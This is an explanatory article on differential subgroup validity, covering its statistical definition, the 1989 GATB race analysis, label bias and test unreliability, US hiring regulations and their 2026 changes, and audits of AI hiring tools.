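# Differential subgroup validity: when features predict an outcome differently across demographic groups

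## What differential subgroup validity means

Differential subgroup validity occurs when a recorded fact about people predicts an outcome differently across demographic groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of criminal records. Women are usually less likely than men with similar records to later commit a violent crime, so a risk score that leaves out gender overstates the danger women pose, and judges who rely on it may treat them too harshly. For this reason, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for men and women.

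The idea comes from the psychology of testing, where researchers asked whether a hiring or college test predicts performance as well for one group as for another. *Same Same, But Different* (Gupta, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a paper on detecting toxic comments, traces the term to 1979 work by Hunter and colleagues. Corbett-Davies and Goel take the shorter phrase "subgroup validity" from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who used it in 2002. In machine learning, the term now refers to one of several reasons why a model trained on everyone's data together can work less well for some groups than for others.

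### The condition

A *feature* is a recorded fact about a person that a test or model uses to predict, such as a test score, a count of past arrests, or the answer to a question about symptoms. X stands for one or more features. The *label*, Y, is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict, such as a new arrest or a missed loan payment. Often Y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A is the person's demographic group. A *pooled model* is one model fit to all groups together without using A, and a *group-specific model* is a model, or part of one, fit separately for each group.

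Differential subgroup validity then has a short definition:

P(Y | X, A) ≠ P(Y | X)

Differential subgroup validity holds if people with the same feature values have different probabilities of the outcome depending on which group they belong to.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out what follows for the best model that anyone could build from the features. Without A, that model returns the outcome rate among everyone who shares a set of feature values. If the rate is the same in every group, the best pooled model is also the best model for each group, and adding A brings no expected gain. If the rate differs, the pooled model cannot be best for everyone, because what it returns is an average:

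P(Y = 1 | X = x) = the sum over groups g of P(A = g | X = x) × P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = g)

The overall rate for a feature value is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the people with that value. A group that makes up 5% of those people has a weight of 5%, so the number its members get mostly reflects other groups' outcomes.

The condition also covers groups that differ only in how common the outcome is. Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without the disease have a certain symptom, but half of the first group has the disease and only a fifth of the second does. Among people with the symptom, 80% in the first group and 50% in the second are ill, so P(Y | X, A) depends on A. Pfohl and colleagues call this label shift, and a model that uses A should predict better here too. They contrast it with covariate shift, where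 the groups differ only in how common the feature values are and the outcome rate at each value is the same. Of the simple patterns they study, covariate shift is the only one in which a single pooled rule is best for every group.

### The same idea in testing

Testing researchers mostly work with straight lines. They plot each person's test score against a later outcome, which they call the criterion (a supervisor's rating, say, or a grade average), and fit a line that predicts the outcome from the score. Four quantities describe the result:

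- The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a line. In this setting it is the *validity coefficient*.
- The slope, b = r(s_y/s_x), is the rise in the predicted outcome for each extra point on the test. Here s_y and s_x are the standard deviations of outcome and score, that is, how widely each is spread.
- The intercept is the mean outcome minus b times the mean score. It sets the height of the line.
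- The standard error of prediction, s_y√(1−r²), is the typical distance between the outcomes people actually have and the outcomes on the line.

*Differential validity* is a difference between groups in the correlation r, while *differential prediction* is a difference in the regression equation, whether in its slope, intercept or error. The two are not equivalent. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 1989 study of a government aptitude test, treats differential prediction as the more important.

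For example, suppose two groups of equal size both average 50 on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, and the correlation between score and outcome is .5 in both, so the slope is .5 × 2/10 = .1 in each. But the mean outcome is 10 in the first group and 9 in the second, which makes the intercepts 5 and 4. The expected outcome for a score of 60 is then 11 in the first group and 10 in the second. A common line predicts 10.5 for both, and at every score its prediction is half a point too low for the first group and half a point too high for the second. Comparing only the validity coefficients would not reveal this error, because they are the same in both groups.

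The reverse can also happen: the correlations can differ even when both groups have the same prediction line. Suppose the line has an intercept of 5 and a slope of .1 in both groups, with a standard error of prediction of 1.73. In the first group, scores again have a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation is .5. In the second, the standard deviation of scores is only 5, that of outcomes is 1.80 instead of 2, and the correlation drops to .28. The test appears to be barely more than half as valid for the second group, yet a given score predicts the same outcome with the same precision in both groups. This can happen when researchers observe only people whom an employer or college selected on the score, which is called range restriction.

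The 1985 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the chapter quotes, accordingly defines bias in terms of the equation. Selection decisions are biased if slopes, intercepts or standard errors differ between groups and test users interpret a given score the same way for everyone. Unequal intercepts under a common slope produce a constant error, as in the example above. With unequal slopes, the error varies with the score, so a common line may be nearly right for low scorers and badly wrong for high scorers. Unequal standard errors leave predictions right on average but less precise for one group. Researchers check for these differences by fitting the line in each group and comparing the results.

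A regression slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio s_y/s_x, and critics have argued that this ratio, rather than anything about the tests, might explain why validity coefficients differ by race. Berry, Barratt and colleagues (2014), in *Can racial/ethnic subgroup criterion‐to‐test standard deviation ratios account for...*, checked this for cognitive ability tests with data on over a million people. In most domains, the ratio accounted for only a relatively small part of the differences in correlation between Asian, black, Hispanic and white test takers, so the differences in validity are mostly not a by-product of unequal spreads. The differences were also small, and Berry and colleagues conclude that any slope differences are unlikely to make the tests underpredict the performance of Asian, black or Hispanic people.

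### Who, how and what

Formulas describe a difference but don't explain its cause. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) sorts the problems that can arise in data collection by whether they concern who is in the data, how the features represent those people, or what is recorded as the outcome.

The "who" question concerns sampling. Clinical trials enrol mainly white patients, for example, so a treatment rule derived from them may fail for other patients. *Group imbalance*, where one group supplies far fewer training records than another, also falls under this question. It can arise even in a representative sample, because a minority group is a smaller share of the population.

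The label a model is trained to predict is often only a proxy for the outcome of interest. An employer wants to identify the best workers but has only performance reviews to train on, and a police department wants to predict crime but has only arrests and victim reports. *Label bias* occurs when the recorded label differs from the outcome of interest and the difference varies by group.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' main example of differential subgroup validity is a question on a medical form. Skin conditions can look different on different skin, so asking patients whether they have a "red rash" produces a feature that is predictive only for some skin colours. They suggest that such questions are included because developers choose features from their own experience and from earlier studies, both of which may reflect relations that hold for the advantaged group. Developers then leave out signs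 that would have been informative for other patients.

Their second example starts with a feature that predicts equally well for everyone. Once colleges use a standardized test to decide whom to admit, applicants have a reason to pay for tutoring and retake the test, but only some can afford to. If coaching raises scores more than it raises later performance, the same score will predict lower performance for coached applicants than for uncoached ones. Using the test for admissions creates this difference, so a check on data from before colleges used it would miss the problem.

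Differential subgroup validity can also come from errors in measuring a feature, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call feature bias. Suppose that the risk of reoffending rises with the number of drug sales a person has made, and rises identically for black and white defendants. Courts see only arrests. Because the police are more likely to arrest black people who commit drug offences, two arrests indicate fewer sales for a black defendant than for a white defendant, so the relation between arrests and risk differs between the groups. As long as the label is accurate, a group-specific model can easily correct for this by learning to give drug arrests less weight for black defendants. Designers often drop such a feature instead, but Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that discarding information has its own dangers.

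The third example, which De-Arteaga and colleagues borrow from them, illustrates that danger. A bank wants to refuse loans to black applicants without appearing to. It estimates default risk from the applicant's neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. Within each neighbourhood, black and white applicants default at similar rates, so the scores have *calibration by group*, which means that people with the same score have the same outcome rate whichever group they belong to. But black applicants live mostly in neighbourhoods with high default rates, so the bank can turn down nearly all of them, including those who would have repaid.

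De-Arteaga and colleagues classify this "algorithmic redlining" under differential subgroup validity, as a deliberate version of what is usually an oversight. It fits awkwardly there, because the bank's scheme depends on neighbourhood having the same relation to default in both groups, and the formal condition requires that relation to differ. Neighbourhood can still have unequal predictive power when the relation is the same. If nearly all black applicants live in high-default areas, neighbourhood hardly varies among them and cannot separate the good risks from the bad, whereas among white applicants it can.

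### Three uses of one term

The slip is common because authors use the term in three senses. Testing researchers mean that the correlation differs across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel, in their fuller discussion, mean that the relation between X and Y differs across groups, which is the sense the formal condition captures. Other authors mean that one fixed model predicts better for some groups than for others. Gupta and colleagues use two of these senses in the same paper. In the abstract, they use the term for predictive relationships that vary across groups, and a page later they use it for a mapping from X to Y whose predictive power differs across groups.

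Like correlation in the test-score examples above, a rule's performance is distinct from the relation between feature and outcome, and it can differ between groups even when that relation is the same. Suppose that in both groups the outcome rate is .8 among people who have a yes/no feature and .2 among people who do not, and that a rule predicts the outcome for everyone with the feature. Half of the first group has the feature, and a tenth of the second. The rule is right for 80% of people in each group, but it identifies 80% of the people in the first group who go on to have the outcome and only 31% in the second. Its false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom it wrongly flags, is 20% in the first group and 3% in the second. The feature predicts the outcome identically in both groups, so separate models would change nothing, but an auditor who looked only at these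 error rates might well conclude that the feature means something different in each.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found something similar in real records of defendants from Broward County, Florida. They fitted a model to predict who would be arrested for a violent offence. In the records, 21% of the black defendants and 12% of the white defendants were. The false positive rate was much higher for black defendants, but the model ranked people about equally well in both groups. One measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The model's AUC was .76 for black defendants and .75 for white defendants.

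*Disaggregated evaluation*, which reports a model's performance separately for each group, is therefore a poor way to detect differential subgroup validity when used alone. Pfohl and colleagues go further and argue that when groups differ in health or circumstances, even a model that is the best possible for every group will usually perform unequally across them. Unequal performance may still be a good reason to worry about a model, but whether a group needs its own rule depends on how the features relate to the outcome in each group.

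### A worked example

Imbalanced data, biased labels and a real difference in how the features relate to the outcome can all lead people to complain that a model works worse for a minority. These three causes behave differently, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model has one yes/no feature that exactly half of each group has, which rules out the effect just described. The groups are called A and B, although A stood for group membership in the formulas. Group A has 800 records, and the outcome rate in A is .8 with the feature and .2 without it. The model predicts the outcome whenever the estimated rate is above .5. Four versions of group B follow, with 200 records in the first three and 20 in the last. The percentages are the share of predictions that match the true outcome, which may differ from the recorded one.

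| Group B | Recorded rate in B, with / without the feature | Pooled rate, with / without | Pooled rule right in A | Pooled rule right in B | B's own rule right in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature uninformative | .5 / .5 | .74 / .26 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Relation reversed | .2 / .8 | .68 / .32 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Same relation as A, half of positives recorded as negatives | .4 / .1 | .72 / .18 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
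| Same relation as A, 20 records | .8 / .2 | .80 / .20 | 80% | 80% | 80%, if 20 records give the right rates |

When the feature is uninformative in B, the pooled rule is no more accurate there than a coin flip. A outnumbers B four to one, but giving the groups equal weight does not help. If the developers count each of B's records four times, the pooled rates move to .65 and .35, but every prediction stays the same, because the rate with the feature stays above .5 as long as A has any weight. A group-specific model does not raise B's accuracy either, but it does correct the probabilities. It gives a member of B with the feature a probability of .5, instead of the .74 from the original pooled model. This correction is useful if a doctor or lender acts on the probability itself. Predicting better for B requires another feature, as it does for patients with dark skin who are asked the "red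 rash" question.

A group-specific model is useful when the relation is reversed, because it raises the share of correct predictions for B from 20% to 80% without lowering it for A. Reweighting the groups can't achieve this. With equal weights, the pooled outcome rate is .5 for both values of the feature, so the feature has no predictive value. With more weight on B, the rule flips and only 20% of predictions for A are right. Adding group membership as a term in a linear model doesn't help either. That term can only raise or lower the whole line for a group, and its fitted value is zero because both groups have the same overall outcome rate, .5. The model has to let the *effect of the feature* differ by group.

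In the third version, B differs from A only in how its outcomes are recorded. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) has a formal model of this kind, in which each positive case in the disadvantaged group has a fixed probability of being recorded as a negative. If that probability is one half, B's true rates of .8 and .2 become recorded rates of .4 and .1. This looks just like differential validity, since the slope is .3 compared with .6 for A, the intercept .1 compared with .2, and the correlation .35 compared with .60. The pooled rule is still right for 80% of B, but developers who score it against the recorded labels will measure only 65% accuracy. If they respond with a group-specific model, it will predict "no" for every member of B, because both recorded rates are below one half. Accuracy then rises to 75% against the recorded labels but falls to 50% against the true outcomes, so the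 remedy that helped B in the reversed case harms B here while appearing to work. This is why Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend group-specific models only where labels are accurate.

The bad labels also affect members of A, because the pooled model doesn't distinguish between groups and its estimate for anyone with the feature drops from .80 to .72. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found a similar effect in models that classify breast density from mammograms. When the researchers corrupted the labels of a randomly drawn set of images, which a model can't distinguish from the rest, the model's learned features shifted consistently across all the images. They also corrupted the labels for one scanner manufacturer at a time. The resulting performance differences between manufacturers depended on the size of the affected group, how separable it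 was, and whether the decision threshold came from clean or biased labels. Separability matters in practice because a pooled model that isn't given group membership may still infer it from the other features, and so learn a group's false labels.

Missing people can also distort the relation if their chance of being missing depends on the outcome. *Recovering from Biased Data* includes this as a separate step before the mislabelling. Suppose B's labels are correct, but half of its positive cases never enter the data while all of its negative cases do. B's rates in the data become .67 and .11. Pfohl and colleagues show more generally that when selection depends on both outcome and group, even a model that is optimal for each group in the collected data may not be calibrated by group in the population.

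Imbalance alone does much less harm. In the last version, B has the same relation as A and supplies only 20 of the 820 records, and the pooled rule works equally well for both groups because the pattern it learned from A also holds for B. B's own records would be a less reliable basis, since each rate would rest on ten people and have a standard error of about .13. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that if group membership adds nothing to prediction, developers could in theory train an accurate model for everyone on white men alone. They observe that calls for representative data matter most where group membership does add information, which creates a tension for anyone who also wants models to ignore it.

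*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) offers some evidence that both situations occur. It compared how well models trained on different groups' records predict outcomes for black women, the least represented of four groups by race and sex. In a dataset on income, black women shared predictive patterns with groups that had plenty of records, so their small number was not much of a concern. In datasets on public health coverage and travel time, they did not share such patterns, so a model trained on too few black women would probably predict less accurately for them.

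A real difference in the relation is harder to notice when one group is small. If B has the reversed relation and only 20 of the 820 records, the pooled rule is wrong for 80% of B, but overall accuracy is 78.5%, compared with 80% if B were just like A. Imbalance can also make predictions less accurate for B when the relation is the same in both groups, if B's members have feature values that are rare in A. A model trained mostly on people under 60 has little basis for predicting the outcome for an 85-year-old, and if most of the 85-year-olds belong to B, most of the bad predictions will be for members of B.

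## The General Aptitude Test Battery and job performance

In the 1960s and 1970s, American psychologists disputed whether employers' hiring tests also predicted the job performance of black applicants. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not require applicants to pass a general intelligence test that disproportionately excluded black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance. Employers now needed evidence that their tests predicted performance, so it mattered in practice whether evidence from white workers also applied to black workers.

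In 1968 the psychologist T. Anne Cleary proposed a definition of bias that testing researchers still use. Under her definition, a test is biased against a group if a common regression line consistently predicts lower outcomes than the group's members achieve, and biased in their favour if it consistently predicts higher ones. Cleary studied college grades, but the definition also applies to supervisors' ratings. A difference in average scores is not bias in this sense, as long as people with the same score perform equally well on average, regardless of group.

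Many researchers studying job tests used a cruder check, testing only whether the correlation between score and performance in each group differed significantly from zero. If it did for white workers but not for black workers, they reported "single-group validity" and concluded that the test was useless for black applicants.

Statistical significance depends on sample size, and the samples of black employees were usually smaller. Suppose the true correlation is .20 in both groups and a study has 166 white and 87 black employees. The white correlation will reach significance nearly three-quarters of the time and the black correlation less than half the time. In about 40% of such studies, the test will look valid only for white employees, even though it is equally valid for both groups.

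Gupta and colleagues trace the term "differential validity" to a 1979 review by Hunter, Schmidt and Hunter. The three pooled the published comparisons and concluded that correlations for black and white people differed about as often as chance would produce. They argued that differential validity by race was mostly an artifact of small samples.

### The 1989 analysis

Data from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) provided a much larger test of the argument. The US Employment Service, a public agency that refers job seekers to employers, used the battery to measure nine aptitudes, which it combined into a composite score for each of five job families. In the 1980s the agency planned to use these scores much more widely for referrals, and a committee of the National Research Council examined the plan. The committee's findings on race are in *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*.

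The committee used all 72 studies in the Labor Department's files that had at least 50 black and 50 nonminority employees. Together they covered 6,290 black and 11,923 nonminority employees. In nearly all of them, the outcome was a supervisor's rating, usually on a standard form that raters filled in for research purposes only.

The average correlation between score and rating was .12 for black employees and .19 for nonminority employees. The correlation was lower for black employees in 48 of the 72 studies, and in a quarter of the studies their correlation was .03 or less. An earlier Labor Department analysis of 113 studies found the same pattern in the two job families that supplied most of the data. The correlations were .15 for black employees and .19 for nonminority employees in one family, and .12 and .20 in the other. The correlations showed no such difference between men and women.

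The two averages are based on too many people for small samples to explain the .07 gap between them. If the true correlations were equal, a gap that large would be about four and a half standard errors from zero. The GATB records show a modest amount of differential validity when the studies are combined, although Hunter, Schmidt and Hunter were right that single studies could not establish it.

The committee then fitted a regression line for each group in each study and compared the lines. It found little difference between the groups in the spread of actual ratings around the line. The standard error of prediction was larger for black employees in 40 studies and smaller in 32. Little difference is expected with correlations this low, because the test barely narrows the range of likely ratings for either group. The factor √(1−r²) in the standard error is .99 when r is .12 and .98 when r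 is .19.

The regression slopes for black and nonminority employees differed significantly, at the .05 level, in only 2 of the 72 studies. In the other 70, the committee fitted a common slope to both groups and tested whether their intercepts differed. The intercepts differed significantly in 26 studies, compared with the three or four expected by chance, and the nonminority line was higher in 25 of those 26. Across all 72 studies, the median gap between the lines was about a quarter of a standard deviation of black employees' ratings.

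An employer would normally use one line for everybody, so the committee also fitted a line to both groups together and compared its predictions for black employees with those from the line for black employees alone. In the median study, the combined line's prediction was .13 standard deviations higher for a black employee with an average score, .05 higher for one who scored a standard deviation below the black average, and .18 higher for one who scored a standard deviation above it. By Cleary's definition, the GATB was not biased against black applicants, and if anything its errors favoured them.

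The committee still concluded that using the test on black applicants without regard to race would bring very modest gains in performance and would exclude a great many of them. With a correlation of .12, choosing a black applicant who scores one standard deviation higher than another raises the expected rating by only .12 standard deviations. Black test takers typically scored about one standard deviation below white test takers. If scores follow a normal distribution and an employer accepts everyone above the white average, 50% of white applicants and 16% of black applicants pass.

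### Testing for a difference in slope or intercept

Researchers usually carry out this comparison with a single equation, called a moderated regression:

Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG

X is the test score, Y is the rating, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. When G is 0, the last two terms are zero, which leaves a line with intercept b0 and slope b1. When G is 1, the line has intercept b0 + b2 and slope b1 + b3. So b3 is the difference in slope between the groups, and b2 is the difference in predicted rating at a test score of zero.

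Researchers test b3 first because the gap between the two lines varies with the score if the slopes are unequal. If b3 is not significantly different from zero, they drop the last term and test b2, which then measures a gap that is the same at every score. The equation does not detect unequal standard errors, so researchers have to compare the scatter around the two lines separately.

A test of b3 has little power, meaning that it often misses a real difference. For each GATB study, the committee computed a t-ratio, the estimated difference in slope divided by its standard error. If the slopes were truly equal, the ratios would average zero, and positive and negative ratios would be about equally common. Instead, 47 were positive (a steeper slope for nonminority employees) and 25 were negative, and the average was .30, significantly above zero. But a study with an expected t-ratio of .30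 will give a significant result only about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when there is no difference. Researchers had for years relied on counting significant results, which could hardly distinguish these two cases.

Detecting the gap between correlations of .12 and .19 with 80% power would take roughly 3,000 people in each group, while the average GATB study had 87 black and 166 nonminority employees. Intercept differences are easier to detect because they are differences in average ratings at a given score, and finding them does not require precise estimates of two slopes. A reviewer who counts significant results across the literature will therefore conclude that slopes are nearly always equal and that intercepts often differ, even if both differ by amounts that matter.

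### Why the common line predicts too high

The committee warned that its results were only as reliable as the supervisors' ratings. If supervisors rate black employees below their actual performance, a test that predicts performance accurately will appear to overpredict it for them. This would be label bias, and the test would appear to favour black applicants because supervisors had underrated black employees.

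The committee drew on two reviews of research on ratings. Kraiger and Ford (1985) collected 74 studies, 14 of which included both black and white raters. White raters placed the average white employee above 64% of black employees, and black raters placed the average black employee above 67% of white employees. Neither training the raters nor telling them that the ratings were for research only made a difference, which casts doubt on one of the safeguards in the GATB studies. Among white raters, the gap was smaller where black people made up more of the workforce studied.

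Taken at face value, these figures suggest a great deal of bias. If both sets of raters favour their own race equally, the two preferences nearly cancel out, leaving almost no real difference in performance between the groups. However, equal favouritism is a strong assumption, and the few studies with black raters may have covered different jobs from the rest.

The second review, by Ford and colleagues (1986), suggests the opposite. It covered 53 studies that had both a supervisor's rating and an objective measure for the same sample, and compared how strongly each correlated with the employee's race. A higher correlation means a larger gap in favour of white employees.

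| Kind of performance | Objective measure | Supervisor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | .21 | .20 |
| Cognitive performance | .34 | .23 |
| Direct performance, such as output, accidents or customer complaints | .16 | .22 |

Ford and colleagues concluded from the first row that rater bias could not be the only source of the gap in ratings. But the averages of .21 and .20 are nearly equal partly by coincidence. For direct performance, which is closest to what an employer wants to know, ratings showed a wider gap than objective measures did. Assuming groups of equal size, the ratings gap was wider by about .13 standard deviations, roughly half the median intercept gap in the GATB studies. Objective measures can be unfair too, since prejudiced customers may complain more often about black employees.

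Rater bias also leaves part of the GATB pattern unexplained. If supervisors deduct the same amount from every black employee's rating, the regression line for black employees drops, but the correlation between test scores and ratings stays the same. The correlation would fall too only if the deductions varied from one employee to the next, for example because some supervisors are prejudiced and others are not.

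Overprediction may also occur because the test leaves out something that affects job performance. Suppose performance depends on both test score and previous experience, and that at any given score black applicants have less experience because they have had less chance to gain it. A line based on the score alone will then overpredict their performance by the effect of experience on performance multiplied by the difference in experience. If one standard deviation of experience raises performance by .3 standard deviations and the groups differ by half a standard deviation of experience, the overprediction is .15 standard deviations of performance. This error comes from relying on one score, and an employer can reduce it by measuring experience too.

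The last explanation requires only that the test be less than perfectly reliable, and it can apply even if nothing is wrong with the ratings and nothing is missing. Let T be a person's true ability, and let the score X be T plus random error. Performance depends on T in the same way in both groups, rising by β for each unit of T. The reliability ρ is the share of the within-group variation in scores that comes from true ability. The groups' average abilities differ by d.

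An employer sees X and has to estimate T. Because a high score is partly luck, the best estimate lies between the score and the average μ of the person's own group:

expected T = ρX + (1 − ρ)μ

Multiplying by β gives expected performance:

expected Y = βρX + β(1 − ρ)μ, plus a constant that is the same for both groups

The slope is βρ in both groups. But the second term depends on the group's average, so the intercepts differ by

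β(1 − ρ)d

With β = .5, ρ = .8 and d = 1, the gap is .5 × .2 × 1 = .10. Suppose the average score is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, and one person from each group scores 1. The first person scored at her group's average, so the best estimate of her ability is 1 and her expected performance is .5. The second person scored well above his group's average, so the best estimate of his ability is .8 and his expected performance is .4. A line fitted to everyone will predict too high for the lower-scoring group, even though ability has the same effect on performance in both groups.

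The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much unreliability could contribute to the GATB result. The observed slope is βρ, which in standard deviation units was at most about .19 in the GATB data. With a reliability of .8 and a score difference of one standard deviation, unreliability would produce a gap of about .05, a fifth of the median gap the committee found. Correlations this low limit how much overprediction unreliability can create.

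### Equal measurement and equal prediction

The derivation has an odd consequence. The test in it measures ability in the same way for everyone, since people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance and write it

P(X | T, A) = P(X | T)

Equal prediction is a different condition, P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X), and the same test violates it. In a series of papers from 1995 onwards, the psychometrician Roger Millsap showed that when a test is imperfect and the groups differ in average ability, the two conditions generally cannot both hold. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts showed in 2008 that if an employer applies one cutoff to a test that measures everyone alike, the share of capable applicants who pass will usually differ between groups with different average ability, and so will the share of those who pass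 who are capable.

The reverse also happens, as Wicherts and Millsap pointed out in 2009: a test can predict equally well for everyone while measuring unfairly. Suppose the test places every member of the lower-scoring group δ below their true ability. Any given score then indicates more ability in that group, which raises its line by βρδ, and the intercept gap becomes

β[(1 − ρ)d − ρδ]

With ρ = .8 and d = 1 as before, a markdown of δ = .25 makes the gap zero, so the two groups' regression lines coincide. The test then passes Cleary's check, although it understates the ability of everyone in one group by a quarter of a standard deviation.

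Both problems appear in real data. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2025) examined the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admission test, at 176 colleges and universities. They rejected measurement invariance between black and white students in 74.5% of the student cohorts and between Hispanic and white students in 29.9%. On average, black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation below white students with the same underlying standing. When the researchers allowed for measurement error in the test, nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences stopped being significant, so unreliability is again only part of the explanation.

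If a difference in prediction comes from the test's unreliability, a group-specific model will predict more accurately by giving members of the lower-scoring group a lower prediction than other people with the same score. A more reliable test reduces the difference without this penalty, because β(1 − ρ)d shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1.

### The dispute over Hispanic applicants

The GATB committee had no comparable data on Hispanic employees, and researchers still disagreed in 2020 and 2021 about the direction of the error for this group. Berry and colleagues estimated in 2020 that cognitive tests underpredict Hispanic employees' job performance by an average of .21 standard deviations. If so, the tests are biased against Hispanic applicants by Cleary's definition. Sackett, Zhang and Berry replied in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel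 Selection* (2021) that the tests overpredict Hispanic employees' performance by .04 to .20 standard deviations.

Both analyses use the same three quantities: the gap between groups in test scores (dx), the gap in job performance (dy), and the validity coefficient (r). In standard deviation units, the majority group's regression line predicts a performance gap of r × dx. The test underpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance if dy is smaller than this and overpredicts it if dy is larger. The black–white figures provide a rough check on the method. The scores differ by about 1 standard deviation and the slope is about .19, which predicts a gap of about .19 in ratings. Ford and colleagues' correlation of .20 corresponds to an actual gap of about .4, so the test should overpredict by about .2, close to what the GATB committee found.

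Berry and colleagues had taken each quantity from a separate set of studies, which is risky when the result is a small difference between small numbers. If dx is .8 and r is .3, the predicted gap is .24. An actual performance gap of .03 would then imply underprediction by .21, and a gap of .30 would imply overprediction by .06. Performance gaps can easily differ by that much between samples from different jobs.

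The reply used 119 studies that each reported all three quantities for the same people. It attributed the reversal partly to this change and partly to different corrections for range restriction. It also criticized the earlier use of a correlation for all groups combined, since the formula needs the correlation within the majority group. The reply has the better design, and Berry is an author of both papers. But the range of its estimates shows that they depend heavily on the corrections, and an error of .04 is barely distinguishable from none.

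### What US rules require

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under these guidelines, an employer must show that a test is valid if it has adverse impact, which generally means that one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. With pass rates of 50% and 16%, as in the example above, the ratio is about a third. One way to show validity is to demonstrate that scores are significantly correlated with important parts of job performance.

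Under the Guidelines, when a test has an adverse impact on a group that makes up a significant part of the labour market, the employer should also generally investigate whether the test is unfair to that group, if technically feasible. In practice the duty falls on test developers and on employers with many people in the same job, because the agencies recognised that small employers have too few people for such a study. An employer may also rely on others' studies of similar jobs. The Guidelines warn that a severely restricted range of scores in one group can make a test falsely appear unfair.

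Their definition of unfairness is less consistent than Cleary's. One passage describes a group that scores lower on a test when "the differences in scores are not reflected in differences" in job performance. Another refers to people who perform better or worse than their scores would indicate by comparison with other groups, which is Cleary's idea. The two descriptions conflict in the case of the GATB, where black and white test takers differed by a standard deviation in scores but by much less in performance. This looks unfair to black applicants under the first description, but under the second the test favoured them.

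Other provisions apply directly to the GATB's weaknesses. Employers should develop rating methods and instructions carefully because supervisors' judgments may be biased, a concern that is greatest where measured performance differs between groups. Test scores must not influence the ratings. The agencies also promised to closely review any test that combines a low correlation with a large sample and a large adverse impact. A large sample can make even a trivial correlation statistically significant, and with 6,290 employees a correlation of .03 is enough.

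If a study finds that a test is unfair, an employer may replace it or change how it is used so that people's chances of selection match their chances of success. The most direct way would be to use a separate regression line or cutoff for each group. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A group-specific model that a statistician would recommend may therefore be illegal to use in hiring.

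The Guidelines may not last much longer. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines' validation requirements are unlawful. The office objects that employers must document 34 "essential" items for a single study correlating test scores with job performance, and argues that such burdens push employers towards hiring by race. It presumes that aptitude tests are related to the job and would impose liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices. On that reading, an employer has little legal reason to study whether a test predicts equally well for all demographic groups.

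The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, plans to withdraw the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency scheduled a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, and a separate proposal to end the related record-keeping duties. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. As of July 2026, the agency had not issued the rule, and the Guidelines were still in effect.

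Withdrawing them would not change the statute. The National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still challenge a test with unequal effects, and that employers would still have to defend it as job-related, but without an official method for doing so. Courts may keep using the old validation principles.

### AI hiring tools

Companies now sell software that scores applicants from their résumés or recorded interviews. Testing such a score for differential prediction would require the same steps as the GATB analysis, which are recording the score, hiring people, measuring their performance, and comparing the regression lines by group. Few such tests have been published.

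*Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020) tested automated scores for social skills at three companies in India and China that were recruiting product engineers. Company staff interviewed applicants without seeing the scores, and the scores predicted the outcomes of those interviews about as well as personality tests do, or better. But an interviewer's decision is a human judgment open to the same doubts as a supervisor's rating. As is typical of such validations, the researchers did not test whether the scores predicted actual job performance, which they left to future work.

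The samples had 59, 226 and 56 applicants, too few to reliably detect a difference as small as the one found for the GATB. Even if the largest sample had been split evenly between two groups, the difference would have had to be very large, such as a correlation of .40 in one group and .05 in the other, for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Zhao and Wei (2026) find similar gaps in a broader review, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*. They coded 40 works on AI recruitment, from early matching systems to agents that search for candidates by themselves, but caution that the sample is not representative. Many systems learn from behaviour such as clicks and applications, which combines the effects of seeing a job, wanting it and being qualified for it. A model can predict this behaviour well without identifying good workers, so Zhao and Wei do not treat better accuracy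 on past records as proof of better hiring or job performance.

Some state and local governments now require bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits do not have to check how well the tools predict job performance. New York City's law, for example, requires auditors to compare the rates at which a tool selects or highly scores people of each sex and race. This comparison is similar to the four-fifths calculation and requires no data on how the people hired later performed.

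## College admission tests and later grades

Many American colleges ask applicants for scores on the SAT or the ACT, two standardized tests that students take towards the end of high school. Researchers check these tests by comparing scores with later college grades. Some studies cover hundreds of thousands of students, so small samples are less of a problem than they were with the GATB. But colleges have grades only for the applicants who enrolled, and a student's average grade depends partly on which courses the student chose. Either problem can make scores appear to predict grades differently across groups when they don't, or hide a real difference.

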